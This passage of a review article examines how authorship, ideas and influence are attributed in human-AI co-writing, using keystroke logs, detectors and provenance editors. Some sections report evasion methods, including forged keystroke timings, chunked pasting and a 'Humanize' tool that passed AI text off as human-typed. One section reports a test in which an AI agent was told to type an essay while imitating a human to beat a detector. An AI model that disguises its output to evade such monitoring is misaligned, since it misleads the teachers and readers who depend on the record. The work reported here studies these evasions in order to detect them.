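# Attributing contributions and influence in human-AI co-writing

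## What there is to attribute: words, ideas, positions and credit

In human-AI co-writing, a person produces a text together with a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People mostly use the model through a writing assistant, software that suggests, drafts or revises text. Anything the assistant offers, from two words to a whole draft, is a suggestion, which the writer may accept, edit or ignore.

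Writing with AI is common. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) cites a study of American newspapers in which a detector classed about 9% of new articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated. It also cites a survey of 1,600 academics, more than half of whom had used AI while reviewing manuscripts. Neither figure distinguishes between kinds of use, such as a reporter typing one line and filing the output or supplying every fact and using AI to smooth the sentences.

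### Four questions

Someone who asks who wrote a text may want to know any of four things:

1. Who produced the words?
2. Who originated the ideas?
3. Did the assistant change the writer's position?
4. Who deserves credit for the text, and who answers for it?

The person who writes the words can be different from the one who supplies the ideas. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, imagine a student who types every word of an essay after twenty turns of chat in which the model proposed the central thesis. Another student dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the model as a typist. Sharma and colleagues describe a peer reviewer who finds the faults in a paper herself (a proof that breaks down when n = 2, a baseline run at a different learning rate) and has a model write the review around them. Counting words would credit the first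 student with the whole essay and the reviewer with almost none of her review, but if ideas are what matters, the reviewer deserves more credit than the student.

How much ideas matter depends on who is judging. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reports earlier research in which academic writers valued ideas and content, while creative writers valued form and language. If a chatbot suggests the subject and the writer composes every line, a poet has kept the part she cares about, but a philosopher may feel she has given away what matters most in her paper.

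Position also includes two things, the stance of the text, which is the side it takes, and the writer's attitude, which is the view she reports when asked. Researchers have to measure these separately because a person can produce a more hostile essay than she would have written alone and still hold her original view.

Credit is a judgment, and measuring words, ideas and positions is not enough to determine it. According to research reviewed in *Who Shaped What?* (2026), people consider originality, effort and control when they assign credit, as well as the amount of human or AI activity. They may also apply a double standard. Sharma and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers consistently gave an AI less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. Responsibility can also differ from credit. A reviewer who signs a machine-drafted review is responsible for its mistakes,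 regardless of how much credit she deserves for the writing.

### Where an assistant enters the work

Much of the research on co-writing relies on a model of composition by the psychologist John R. Hayes and the rhetoric scholar Linda Flower. Their 1980 version separated the writer and her long-term memory from the task environment, and divided the work into planning, translating ideas into language, and reviewing. A component called the monitor represented how each writer usually orders these activities, since some people plan everything first and others plan as they go. *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (Hayes, 2012) describes a later version with four processes: proposing ideas, translating them into language, transcribing the language onto the page, and evaluating the results. The model did not include transcribing until 2001, because researchers had assumed that adults do it too automatically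 for it to matter. Hayes dropped planning and revising as separate processes because he argued that a written plan or a revision is itself a piece of writing that uses all four.

An assistant can take over any of these. Autocomplete that finishes a half-typed phrase does a little translating and transcribing, while a chatbot that answers a request for a thesis does the proposing. *CoCo Matrix* (Wan and Li, 2024) adapted the Flower and Hayes model to co-writing and used it to sort thirty-four published systems. It found little work on systems suited to having the software explore a wide range of plans while the person focuses on putting them into words. Word counts are most misleading about who contributed the ideas when the work is divided this way.

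### Autocomplete, chat and agents

Inline autocomplete shows a continuation at the cursor. In Google Docs, the writer presses Tab to accept it and, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply*, keeps typing to reject it. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines a research tool in which a suggestion appears after about two seconds without typing and disappears when typing resumes. Once accepted, suggested words look the same in the document as typed ones. Rejected suggestions don't remain in the document, so only software that logs what it displayed, as well as what the writer typed, preserves them.

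When a writer uses a chat assistant beside a document, she asks for a paragraph, reads the reply and inserts or copies what she wants. The document then contains what she took, and the conversation, if anyone kept it, contains her instructions and everything she declined. The conversation is often a fuller record than autocomplete leaves, because she has to spell out what she wants. The record can still be incomplete, because a user who asks the drafting tool in Google Docs for a new version cannot go back to the previous one. According to Google (2026), the edits that its Gemini model suggests across a document are visible only to the user who requested them until she approves them, so a co-author sees the approved wording and none of the alternatives.

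An agent edits the document itself, often in several steps from one instruction. Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) announced in April that this had become the default for subscribers to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Premium. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* explains that the user can undo changes or view earlier versions, but that Word tracks the agent's changes only if Track Changes is on, and the agent cannot switch it on. When the agent rewrites a paragraph, it may also delete a comment that a colleague had attached there, which removes evidence of who argued for what.

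Kim and colleagues found that software with more autonomy supplied a smaller share of the ideas. They counted requirements, the smallest checkable conditions that a piece of work should meet, and asked who had introduced each. In academic writing, the model introduced 33% of them in chat and 5% in an agent setting. The agent logs came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind current models, and from a different collection of sessions, so the gap may not hold for the agents people use now. The result does show that typing a document is separate from deciding what goes into it.

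### Records, texts and testimony

Evidence about a co-written text comes from records of the writing process, the finished text, the writer's own account, and experiments with a control group.

The fullest record is a process log, a time-stamped list of every insertion, deletion and suggestion in a session. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) describes the CoAuthor dataset, which holds 1,445 sessions with suggestions from GPT-3. Such a log largely settles who produced the words if the writer worked only in the software, but a sentence that she read on her phone and retyped would appear in the log as her own.

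Researchers disagree about how much a record can establish about ideas. In *Nobody Did This*, a workshop proposal, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) argue that no log can establish whether the person or the software came up with a framing, or how well the person would defend it if a colleague objected. They designed an exercise in which groups receive a final report, its drafts and a provenance record (where each part of the text came from and how it changed), and must say who had the idea for the central framing, whose position won when two collaborators disagreed, and who should answer for the main claim if it proves wrong. The organisers predict that the groups will find no definitive answers. Because they construct the materials themselves, this prediction illustrates their argument more than it tests it.

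Kim and colleagues are more hopeful. Their software, CoTrace, uses language models to break a conversation into small actions and link each requirement to the actions that introduced or prompted it. In manual checks of sampled dialogues, its accuracy was above 90%. Across 638 real conversations, models did 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and 96–99% of the execution. The conflict is smaller than it first appears. CoTrace makes good use of the transcript's record of who first put something into words in the conversation, but the transcript doesn't show what the writer already had in mind before her first prompt.

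Most readers have only the finished text. Stylometry, which infers authorship from measurable features of style, and commercial AI detectors also use only that text. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of text that such methods cannot reliably identify: a human draft polished by a model, a human draft translated by a model, human prose that happens to resemble AI prose, and an AI draft polished by a human. A teacher might allow the first and forbid the last, though the two finished texts could be nearly identical.

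A writer can report what she intended, which neither a log nor the text records, but writers misjudge their own work. When Kim and colleagues showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations, the participants' ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. The group was small, and some participants may have deferred to the analysis. Still, a change that large means that either the earlier or the later ratings were very inaccurate.

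### Influence as a counterfactual

To say that an assistant influenced a writer is to compare what happened with something that did not happen: what she would have written, and thought, without it. Let *Y* be an outcome, such as the number of critical sentences in an essay or an answer on a survey scale. Writer *i* has two potential outcomes, *Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) with the assistant and *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0) without it, and the assistant's influence on her is the difference:

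*Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) − *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0)

She writes the essay once, so one of the two terms is always missing. Asking her to write it again unaided would not supply it, because she has already read the suggestions. Inspecting the essay more closely does not help either, because the essay is only one of the two outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, which *Problem of causal inference* traces to Donald Rubin's work of 1974 and to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, concludes that nobody can measure the effect on a single person.

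An experiment avoids the problem for groups. If chance decides who writes with the assistant, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the assistant's average influence. Researchers have used this design with opinionated assistants, whose suggestions favour one side of a question, to look for shifts in both essays and attitudes. The average could be zero even if the assistant influenced every writer, since half may have moved one way and half the other. The estimate also depends on whether the comparison group writes alone or with a more neutral assistant.

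Without a comparison, a reader could badly overestimate how much a writer borrowed from an AI. In a small experiment reported in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote both with and without an AI suggestion, and the researchers scored how closely each text resembled the AI's. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, texts written with the suggestion averaged 0.676 and those written without it averaged 0.642, a gap small enough to be chance (p = 0.086). Most of the resemblance evidently came from answering the same assignment. Other measures did show an effect. With the suggestion, word overlap rose from 0.093 to 0.108, and agreement in sentiment about particular aspects of the topic more than doubled, from 0.040 to 0.092.

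### A rejected suggestion

An invented case raises all four questions. A woman is writing a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. She types a sentence about keeping up with her cousins abroad and pauses. The assistant suggests, "Social media is addictive, and many users cannot put it down." She dislikes the suggestion and keeps typing, and it disappears. She writes, "My brother gave up cigarettes in a month and has been trying to give up Instagram for three years."

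The words are all hers. The document holds no trace of the offer, and even a complete log would credit her with every character.

The idea may be the assistant's. A log would show that the suggestion came first and her sentence followed a few seconds later, but her brother may have been on her mind from the start, and addiction is a fairly common topic in discussions of social media. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions on this same question. When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they would write something of their own on it were 1.65 times as high. For a topic that 10% of people would otherwise have raised, that means about 15%. The researchers call their work "not strictly causal" because the assistant bases its suggestions on the text so far, so a writer already heading towards addiction would tend to get suggestions about addiction. Even a causal estimate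 would apply to writers in general and would not show where this one sentence came from.

The session alone is not enough to judge whether the software changed her position. The piece now has one warm sentence and one rueful one, but she might have had those mixed feelings before she started. Surveying her before and after would help, although writing an essay can shift a person's views even without software, so the survey would also need to include people who wrote on the question unaided.

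Most readers would readily credit her with the sentence about her brother, and she is responsible for it if he never smoked. If an editor who pays for fresh angles saw the log, they might want to discuss where this one came from.

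## Keystroke logs: the CoAuthor dataset and its reanalysis

Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) recorded 1,445 writing sessions keystroke by keystroke for *CoAuthor*, to see what a language model contributes when people write with it. They recruited 63 writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $2.50 a session to spend at least ten minutes on a story or an essay. The 830 stories began from prompts on a Reddit forum, including one about a pig who builds a house out of depleted uranium. The 615 essays answered questions from *The New York Times*, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes.

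When a writer pressed Tab, a box appeared with up to five suggestions from GPT-3, none longer than a sentence. Selecting a suggestion added it to the end of the text, and continuing to type dismissed them all. The researchers set up four instances of the model, which differed in how random their output was. The average session produced 418 words. Writers asked for suggestions about twelve times per session, accepted one 72.3% of the time, and wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves.

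Each event in the log has a name, a time and a source, which is either the user or the API through which the editor reached GPT-3. *Visual representation of co-authorship with GPT-3*, by Shibani, Rajalakshmi and colleagues, includes an extract in which a writer types a line break, asks for suggestions and selects one. The next insertion, "Priscilla smiled at him, and he walked over to her table," has the API as its source. Anyone can download the sessions from the CoAuthor website or watch replays of them, and researchers were still reanalysing them in 2026.

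### Replaying a log

A program can rebuild the document as it stood at any moment of a session. It starts with an empty buffer, which is simply a list of characters, and applies the logged events in order. Shibani and colleagues did this to work out who had written each sentence. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), Davalos and Zhang went down to single characters, each of which carries a label for its origin. The procedure has four steps:

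1. Load the opening prompt and label its characters as the researchers' own, so that they count for neither side.
2. At each insertion, put the new characters where the log places them and label every one with the source of the event.
3. At each deletion, remove the characters and add them to a tally of deletions for the source on their labels, no matter who deleted them.
4. After the last event, count the characters that remain under each label.

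For a source *s* (the writer or the model), let *I<sub>s</sub>* be the number of characters it inserted and *D<sub>s</sub>* the number of those that someone later deleted. Its survival rate is the fraction of its characters that reached the final text:

survival<sub>*s*</sub> = (*I<sub>s</sub>* − *D<sub>s</sub>*) / *I<sub>s</sub>*

Its share of the text is its surviving characters divided by everyone's:

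share<sub>*s*</sub> = (*I<sub>s</sub>* − *D<sub>s</sub>*) / [(*I*<sub>writer</sub> − *D*<sub>writer</sub>) + (*I*<sub>model</sub> − *D*<sub>model</sub>)]

Suppose a writer types a sentence about a ferry and accepts a suggestion for the next one. She changes one word of the suggestion, then accidentally deletes another and retypes it.

| Event | Writer's characters in the text | Model's characters in the text |
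|---|---|---|
| She types "The ferry was late." and a space | 20 | 0 |
| She accepts "Nobody on the dock seemed surprised." | 20 | 36 |
| She deletes "dock" | 20 | 32 |
| She types "pier" | 24 | 32 |
| She deletes "surprised" by accident | 24 | 23 |
| She types "surprised" again | 33 | 23 |

The finished text has 56 characters, of which 33, or 59%, are hers. The model's survival rate is 23/36, or 64%. Just before the accident, her share was 43% and the model's survival rate was 89%. The accident changed these figures without changing the wording, because the label records which source inserted each character. A retyped word is therefore credited to whoever retyped it, regardless of where it first came from.

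Shares also depend on the unit counted. Shibani and colleagues counted sentences in the same sessions and found an average of about 29 per text, 4 of them from the prompt. Of the rest, the writer alone produced about 66%, GPT-3 alone about 3%, and the two together 31%. GPT-3 therefore contributed to about a third of the new sentences, although it supplied little more than a quarter of the text. Individual sessions varied widely. One writer asked for suggestions twice, rejected them both times and wrote all 26 new sentences alone. In another session, GPT-3 alone supplied 22 of the 32 new sentences.

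### Bursts, pauses and what survives

People type in bursts separated by pauses. By convention, researchers end a burst at a pause of two seconds, because they attribute shorter pauses mostly to the mechanics of typing and longer ones to planning. Davalos and Zhang compared the lengths of these bursts with those of the model's insertions. They count 1,447 sessions in CoAuthor, two more than Lee and colleagues do, which makes no practical difference to the results.

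In the 1,253 sessions with at least three model insertions, those insertions had a geometric mean length of 67.8 characters, compared with 35.7 for the writer's own bursts. (A geometric mean gives less weight to a few very long bursts.) Davalos and Zhang measure the gap with *d<sub>z</sub>*, the average within-session difference in log length divided by the standard deviation of those differences, and get 1.13, which is large. Even so, length alone would often not be enough to identify the model's insertions, because they were longer than the top 5% of the writer's own bursts in only 19% of sessions.

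The size of this gap depends heavily on the two-second threshold. With a threshold of half a second, *d<sub>z</sub>* rises to 3.73, and with three seconds it falls to 0.52. This is because a longer threshold joins more typing into each burst but does not change the length of an inserted suggestion. The direction of the result is robust, since the model's insertions were longer at every threshold tried. CoAuthor also capped suggestions at 30 tokens (words or parts of words), so an assistant that inserts whole paragraphs would produce a much larger gap.

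Writers kept most of the text they accepted from GPT-3, deleting 7.2% of its characters and 9.6% of their own. Some writers may have accepted suggestions uncritically, but the 7.2% covers only sentences that a writer had already picked, often from a list of several, and writers turned down more than a quarter of the lists they asked for. Some of the deletions of their own text presumably corrected typing errors, which GPT-3 makes less often. Shibani and colleagues found that writers edited about 18% of suggestions right after accepting them.

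Timing offers a little more evidence. After accepting a suggestion, writers paused for a median of 2.8 seconds, about 19 times their usual gap of 144 milliseconds between keystrokes. They may have been rereading the suggestion or planning the next sentence. Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that the survival rate is consistent both with writers handing over some of their thinking and with writers sensibly keeping good sentences.

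Programmers treated the model's work very differently from writers. Davalos and Zhang also analysed RealHumanEval, a set of editor records from people solving short programming tasks with AI help. Of the autocomplete suggestions they accepted, programmers discarded 62.2% and left only 13.7% unchanged. They discarded 81.1% of the passages they copied from chat and left none unchanged. One possible reason is that code fails visibly when it is wrong, and a weak sentence does not.

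The contrast is probably real, but 92.8% and 13.7% measure different things. For prose, the researchers counted surviving characters, while for code they looked for whole suggestions in snapshots taken every 15 to 45 seconds. The ferry suggestion above would score 64% on the first measure and count as a failure on the second. The people, tasks and suggestion lengths also differed.

### Delegation and ordinary collaboration

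Teachers who allow AI often want to know whether a student collaborated with the model or delegated the writing to it, meaning that the model produced nearly all of the text and the student edited it lightly. Davalos and Zhang tested whether they could distinguish the two using a log with no labels showing whether text came from the writer or the model. They sorted the real sessions into minimal use, with fewer than three model insertions, and collaboration, with three or more, and added 400 sessions of delegation. They trained a classifier on eight features, including the length of the largest burst, how much burst lengths varied, the frequency of pauses and the proportion of text deleted.

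They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision (*P*) is the fraction of the classifier's positive calls that are right, and recall (*R*) is the fraction of true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Condition | Writing sessions | Median largest burst (characters) | Pauses of 2 seconds or more per 100 events | F1, writing | F1, code |
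|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal use (for code, no AI) | 194 | 242 | 1.5 | 0.610 | 0.590 |
| Collaboration | 1,253 | 167 | 3.3 | 0.940 | 0.701 |
| Delegation (simulated) | 400 | 1,477 | 10.0 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The classifier mistook only one of the 1,447 real writing sessions for delegation. It was much worse at telling minimal use from collaboration, and its score of 0.940 for collaboration is somewhat inflated because most of the real sessions belonged to that group. Davalos and Zhang consider this weakness harmless because neither kind of session is misconduct. But timing would give little help to a teacher who has banned AI altogether and wants to identify a student who accepted an occasional sentence.

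The delegated sessions in this experiment were simulated, because Davalos and Zhang found no public record of people pasting in AI text and touching it up. Their program pastes one to three blocks that make up 90–98% of the document, then edits 3–12% of the characters at a pace sampled from a real writer, with pauses long enough for reading. A session built around a very large paste will have a very large largest burst, and the researchers acknowledge that the separation is "partly by construction". The experiment shows that the features pick up this behaviour when it occurs, but not how often students do it or how well the classifier would work on their coursework.

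A much simpler rule, flagging any session whose largest burst exceeds 511 characters, catches 97% of the simulated cases, nearly as many as the full classifier. But it also flags 1.7% of the real sessions, or about 25 sessions in which nobody had delegated anything. If delegation were rare, say 20 of 1,000 essays, the rule would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 17 others, so nearly half of its flags would be false. The full classifier avoids most of these errors because it also uses pauses and variation.

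A student who knew about the classifier could try to evade detection by pasting AI text in smaller chunks, but the classifier still caught 82.5% of cases when the simulated paste was split this way. Davalos and Zhang say that retyping the AI's text at an ordinary pace would defeat such timing features entirely.

### Telling composing from copying

A student could retype a chatbot's whole essay from her phone, and a keystroke log would attribute the text to her. Researchers have tried to detect copying from the rhythm of the typing. Someone who is composing stops to think and goes back to insert and delete phrases, while someone who is copying only has to read and type. *Detecting contract cheating using learning analytics* (2019) reported that patterns of bursts and writing speed distinguished free writing from two copying tasks.

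*LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025) reviews a 2024 experiment in which one group composed argumentative essays and another retyped them while software logged their keystrokes. A classifier trained on pauses, bursts, insertions and deletions distinguished the two groups with 99% accuracy. One useful feature was the ratio of final text to all text typed, which averaged 0.95 for people who retyped essays and 0.82 for people who composed them, since the composers deleted more.

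The copyists in that experiment had to reproduce the essays word for word, which is the easiest case for a detector. Roh and colleagues asked 69 Korean students to write their own answers, retype answers from ChatGPT, and paraphrase answers from ChatGPT. The classifiers recognised 94–100% of the retyped answers but only 71–87% of the paraphrased ones, depending on the classifier and the features it used. They mostly mistook the other paraphrased answers for the students' own work. They also misclassified 5–17% of the students' own answers. Human readers who saw only the texts recognised only 42% of the paraphrased answers, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

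Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, found a similar drop. Their two detectors based on decision trees had F1 scores of about 0.90 on retyped ChatGPT answers and 0.76 on paraphrased ones. A neural network did better on the paraphrased answers, at 0.87, but it missed about 17% of the assisted answers and wrongly flagged about 17% of the genuine ones, which is far too many for a disciplinary process. Forged keystroke timings also fooled some of the detectors until the researchers trained them on examples of the forgery.

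Accuracy often falls further when the conditions change. In the Korean experiment, classifiers that relied on fine timing dropped below 72% when the researchers trained them on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, or the reverse. Classifiers that used pauses and bursts were more accurate, at 81–87%. When Mehta and colleagues trained a detector on two older typing datasets and tested it on their ChatGPT data, it put almost every answer in one class, misclassifying 95% of one kind of answer and 1% of the other. Its F1 score was 0.72, compared with about 0.67 for a detector that called every answer assisted on an evenly divided set.

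In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) looks for a sign that may be more closely tied to thinking. People who are composing should slow down when the content becomes more complex, while copyists have less reason to. Condrey, who works at the company Writerslogic, found a correlation of 0.35–0.55 between complexity and the gap between keystrokes in composed text, and below 0.15 in copied text. On data from 4,971 writers, a classifier using seven keystroke features reached an AUC of 0.83 when tested on people it had not seen. This means that the classifier would rank a randomly chosen positive case below a randomly chosen negative one about one time in six. Its output is weak evidence on its own but useful alongside other evidence.

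The 99% figure therefore holds for people copying word for word under the classifier's training conditions. A student who rewords the chatbot's answer as she types is doing some composing, so her keystrokes look like those of someone composing.

### What a complete log leaves out

Even a log that captures every event in the editor omits anything the writer did before opening it. A person who drafts an essay by hand and then types it up will produce the smooth, linear record of a copyist, because she is copying her own work. Typing rhythm can suggest that a text already existed, but it can't show who wrote it. The training data can make this problem worse. In one of the older datasets that Mehta and colleagues used, participants had written the "copied" texts themselves, so a detector trained on it learns to treat retyping one's own work as a sign of cheating.

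Pasting causes the same confusion. Davalos and Zhang point out that a writer who drafts in another program, dictates, or pastes in an instructor's template can leave a record that looks like delegation. In CoAuthor, the source of each insertion is certain because the suggestions came from inside the editor. When text comes from outside the editor, a log can record only that the user pasted it.

Ideas are even harder to trace, because a writer can take an idea from a suggestion without using any of its words. Lee and colleagues measured a small part of this by searching accepted suggestions for names of people, places and other things that had not yet appeared in the text, then checking whether the writer used those names later. In stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers reused 20% of those names. Given how many suggestions the average writer accepted, that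 is roughly one reused name for every four stories. In essays, 7% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers reused 14% of those names.

In a story about a shapeshifter who keeps dating the same woman in different bodies, GPT-3 introduced a Dr. John, and the writer then used him in the plot. Another writer had been trying to name a rich athlete and was delighted when the model suggested Chadwick. Whenever a writer types a name that the model introduced, the buffer records the letters as the writer's.

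The method misses a character who reappears as "he", and it doesn't measure the influence of suggestions that writers dismissed, which Lee and colleagues think may also have inspired them. Names are also easier to trace than arguments, since software can search for them. If a writer accepts a sentence arguing that college athletes risk injury without pay, deletes it, and makes the same argument in her own words, there may be no distinctive word to search for. In the log, the suggestion will have a survival rate of zero and the paragraph will appear to be entirely her own.

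## Writing environments that record and certify the process

Researchers can trust a keystroke log they recorded themselves, but a student suspected of using a chatbot needs a record that her teacher, who did not watch her write, will also trust. Several companies and research groups now build editors that produce such records. These editors keep a process log, often include an AI assistant whose output they can label as it arrives, and turn the log into a provenance record the writer can show to others.

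### An early version for the writer's own use

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) presented HaLLMark, a creative-writing editor with a GPT-4 chat window beside the text. HaLLMark stored each prompt and reply on a card, sorted the prompts into requests for new text and requests for edits, and placed them on a timeline of the session. Words that a writer pasted from a reply turned orange, for "AI-written". Any words she then changed lost the colour and counted as hers.

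She could also mark a passage green, for "AI-influenced", if she had taken an idea from the model but not its wording. Hoque and colleagues tried to find such passages automatically by measuring how closely the text resembled GPT-4's replies, but judged the results too unreliable to use, so the green label depended entirely on the writer's judgment.

Thirteen writers each spent 20 minutes on a story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another in a plain editor with GPT-4. AI-written text made up 3.48% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.66% of the others, although the writers sent about as many prompts in both editors. They also said they would be more comfortable publishing the HaLLMark stories under their own names (4.92 against 3.39 on a 7-point scale), but this difference is only suggestive because the group was so small.

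One participant watched the percentage and reworded the machine's text because of it. Rewording turns orange text into the writer's own, so part of the drop may have come from writers editing GPT-4's sentences more rather than using them less. Two participants thought the display could make some writers nervous about overusing the model.

Hoque and colleagues meant HaLLMark for reflection and for preparing disclosures, so it let writers edit their own recorded history. That also made the history poor evidence for anyone who doubted the writer. The researchers worried that publishers might use it for surveillance anyway. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested an editor that marks suggestions only until the writer accepts them. A suggestion first appears in grey, then turns black like the rest of the text once accepted.

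### Humanly: rules, log and certificate

Humanly, the platform Zhu and colleagues released in July 2026, takes control of the record away from the writer. Its three roles are an owner who sets the rules, a writer who works under them, and a verifier who inspects the result. In a course, the instructor would usually be the owner and verifier, and the student would be the writer. Someone writing a personal document is both owner and writer, and can send the result to any reader.

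The owner chooses from fourteen groups of settings. AI help can be off, limited to polishing selected text, limited to chat, or fully available. An instructor could allow polishing only, block pasting, attach two articles as view-only PDFs, and set a time limit and a minimum length. If she allows chat, she can also list kinds of requests the assistant must refuse and limit how much each student uses the assistant. Humanly shows students these rules before they start and saves the rules with the session.

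The log uses 27 labels for what happens next. They cover typing, deleting, copying and pasting, as well as leaving the page and returning to it. Eight of them concern AI, including chat, text inserted from a reply, and one-click actions such as "Simplify" and "Make formal". Five more mark patterns that may deserve a closer look:

- text that accumulates unusually fast
- text from a source the software did not track
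- frequent exits from the page
- attempts to copy or paste when the rules forbid it
- requests that the assistant refused

When the student submits, Humanly closes the record and issues a certificate. The certificate contains the rules, the log, a replay of the writing, and figures for how much of the final text was typed, pasted or AI-assisted. It also records any detectors the owner turned off. The instructor can then see, for example, that the student used "Fix grammar" on her second paragraph, as the rules allowed, or that she pasted 300 words at once.

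Humanly's server digitally signs selected fields with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the fields have not changed since they were signed. If a student changed "40% AI-assisted" to "4%" in a signed field, the check would fail. The signature does not show that the original log was accurate. Anyone can run Humanly on their own server, so a verifier also needs to know who holds the private key.

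### How well it worked

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 30 owners, who set up a task, 30 writers, who completed one, and 30 verifiers, who examined screenshots of a certificate. All the average ratings were above the midpoint of a 5-point scale. Verifiers were the most positive, averaging 4.34 for usability and 4.36 for fairness and trust. Writers averaged 3.73 on a measure that combined accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety about the recording, and some were uneasy about being watched so closely.

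These ratings show that people found the certificates clear, but not whether a reader could use one to tell an honest session from a dishonest one, which an instructor needs to know. High trust would be a drawback if readers misunderstood the certificates.

An AI agent can operate a browser and enter an essay through the keyboard, which a simple log would record as typing by the student. Humanly also has an optional typing detector, which uses rhythm and editing behaviour to estimate how likely it is that software did the typing, and lists the features that contributed most to the estimate. The detector returns no verdict when it has too little timing data.

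To test it, the researchers gave people and OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, the same essay question in the style of an English proficiency exam. In some sessions, they told the agent to behave like a human. The detector caught 17 of the 20 agent sessions and wrongly flagged none of the 17 human ones. Three general-purpose language models also classified the logs. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, caught 18 agent sessions but wrongly flagged one human session, while GPT-5.1 caught only three agent sessions.

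The detector clearly separated these two groups, but seventeen people are too few to show that false accusations are rare. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 16% of human sessions, all seventeen would pass about one time in twenty. A 16% rate would mean about 32 false flags among 200 honest students. Someone who knows what a detector measures can also fake typing patterns to match.

### What the commercial tools record

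Grammarly Authorship works inside editors such as Google Docs and Microsoft Word once the writer turns it on. It reads the clipboard to distinguish text copied from ChatGPT from text copied from Wikipedia, though text from a private browsing window counts as unknown (Grammarly, 2024). Its report colours each passage by source and includes a replay. According to Grammarly's *Authorship*, a school cannot see the report unless the student shares it. But the same page suggests that instructors ask for a report with each assignment, which would leave their students little choice about sharing it.

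The labels can mislead even when the tracking works. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) describes how a user could paste in AI text, run it through Grammarly's "Humanize" tool, and get a report that listed it under "Typed by a Human". After the site publicised this, Grammarly moved text rephrased by its AI to "Copied from a Source". This corrected the mislabeling, but apparently a paragraph that a writer composed and then had Grammarly rephrase now also counts as copied. A third category, "Unknown", included text typed before the writer turned tracking on, text from desktop programs, and whole drafts that Google's Gemini had generated inside the document.

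Turnitin Clarity is closer to Humanly. Students write in Turnitin's web editor, and the instructor decides whether they can use its AI assistant, according to Turnitin's *Introduction to the Clarity Assignment*. The instructor gets a playback, the full AI chat and a list of pasted passages that notes whether the student later changed them. The report flags pasted words when they exceed 50% of the final word count, and separately when they exceed 40% of all the words added during writing. It also flags unusually fast writing and little revision. Writing time includes only typing and selecting, so rereading a draft for ten minutes adds nothing to the total.

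Clarity recognises text pasted from its own assistant. For text from an outside chatbot, it relies on Turnitin's AI detector, which schools must buy separately and which gives results only for pasted blocks of 300 words or more. A detector's results can conflict with the same company's records of how a text was written. When Zhu and colleagues had GPTZero's writing assistant generate a passage in Google Docs, GPTZero's separate scan rated it as human.

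Most people already have ordinary version history, which is a much less complete record. Google Docs shows who edited a file and when, but Google's *Find what's changed in a file* warns that the software may merge revisions, and the owner can permanently delete them. Word keeps versions only of files stored in Microsoft's cloud. Users with personal accounts can retrieve the last 25 versions, according to Microsoft's *View previous versions of Office files*.

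Microsoft (2026) announced in June that Word users could turn on Track Changes through Copilot, its AI assistant, which would then mark its edits word by word. This removes a limitation of the earlier agent. Tracked changes show a co-author which words Copilot replaced, but not what the user asked it to do.

### When one request rewrites a passage

The missing request matters most when an agent makes many changes at once. Suppose a woman types, "The libary closed in March and nobody asked the children were they would go." She tells an agent to fix the spelling, lead with the children and make it the opening of a letter to the council. The agent returns, "You closed our library without consulting the thirty children who did their homework there."

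Version history would hold both sentences, but they share only the words "closed", "the" and "children", so comparing them cannot establish whether "without consulting" is a revision of "nobody asked" or a new accusation. More generally, any link between old and new wording inferred from saved versions is a guess, because, as *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) points out, correcting a word leaves the same two versions as deleting it and independently writing the replacement.

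Xiao's software, Reactant, collects the missing information as the agent works. The writer puts a short instruction next to the passage it concerns, like a comment for a co-author. She can mark which words the agent may change and which it must leave alone. A general-purpose agent such as Claude Code or Codex then carries out the instructions one at a time. Reactant stores each instruction as a transaction containing the exact request, its scope, and the text before and after.

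The agent must also submit a list of its edits that labels each changed stretch of text as added, deleted or transformed. In Xiao's example, proofreading changes "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday" to "We received the report from the editor yesterday." The list has three entries: "recieved" is transformed into "received", "the" is added before "report", and the duplicate "the" before "editor" is deleted. Reactant checks that the entries match the stored text and that, together with the unchanged words, they reproduce the new version. A reader can trace a word to its earlier forms by following the "transformed" entries back through successive transactions. Xiao calls this word-level lineage.

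If the woman with the library letter had made her requests separately, the history would look like this:

| Request | Text afterwards | What the lineage could show |
|---|---|---|
| None (her own draft) | The libary closed in March and nobody asked the children were they would go. | Starting text |
| Proofread | The library closed in March, and nobody asked the children where they would go. | Two spellings corrected, one comma added |
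| Revise: lead with the children | Nobody asked the children where they would go when the library closed in March. | Her clauses in a new order |
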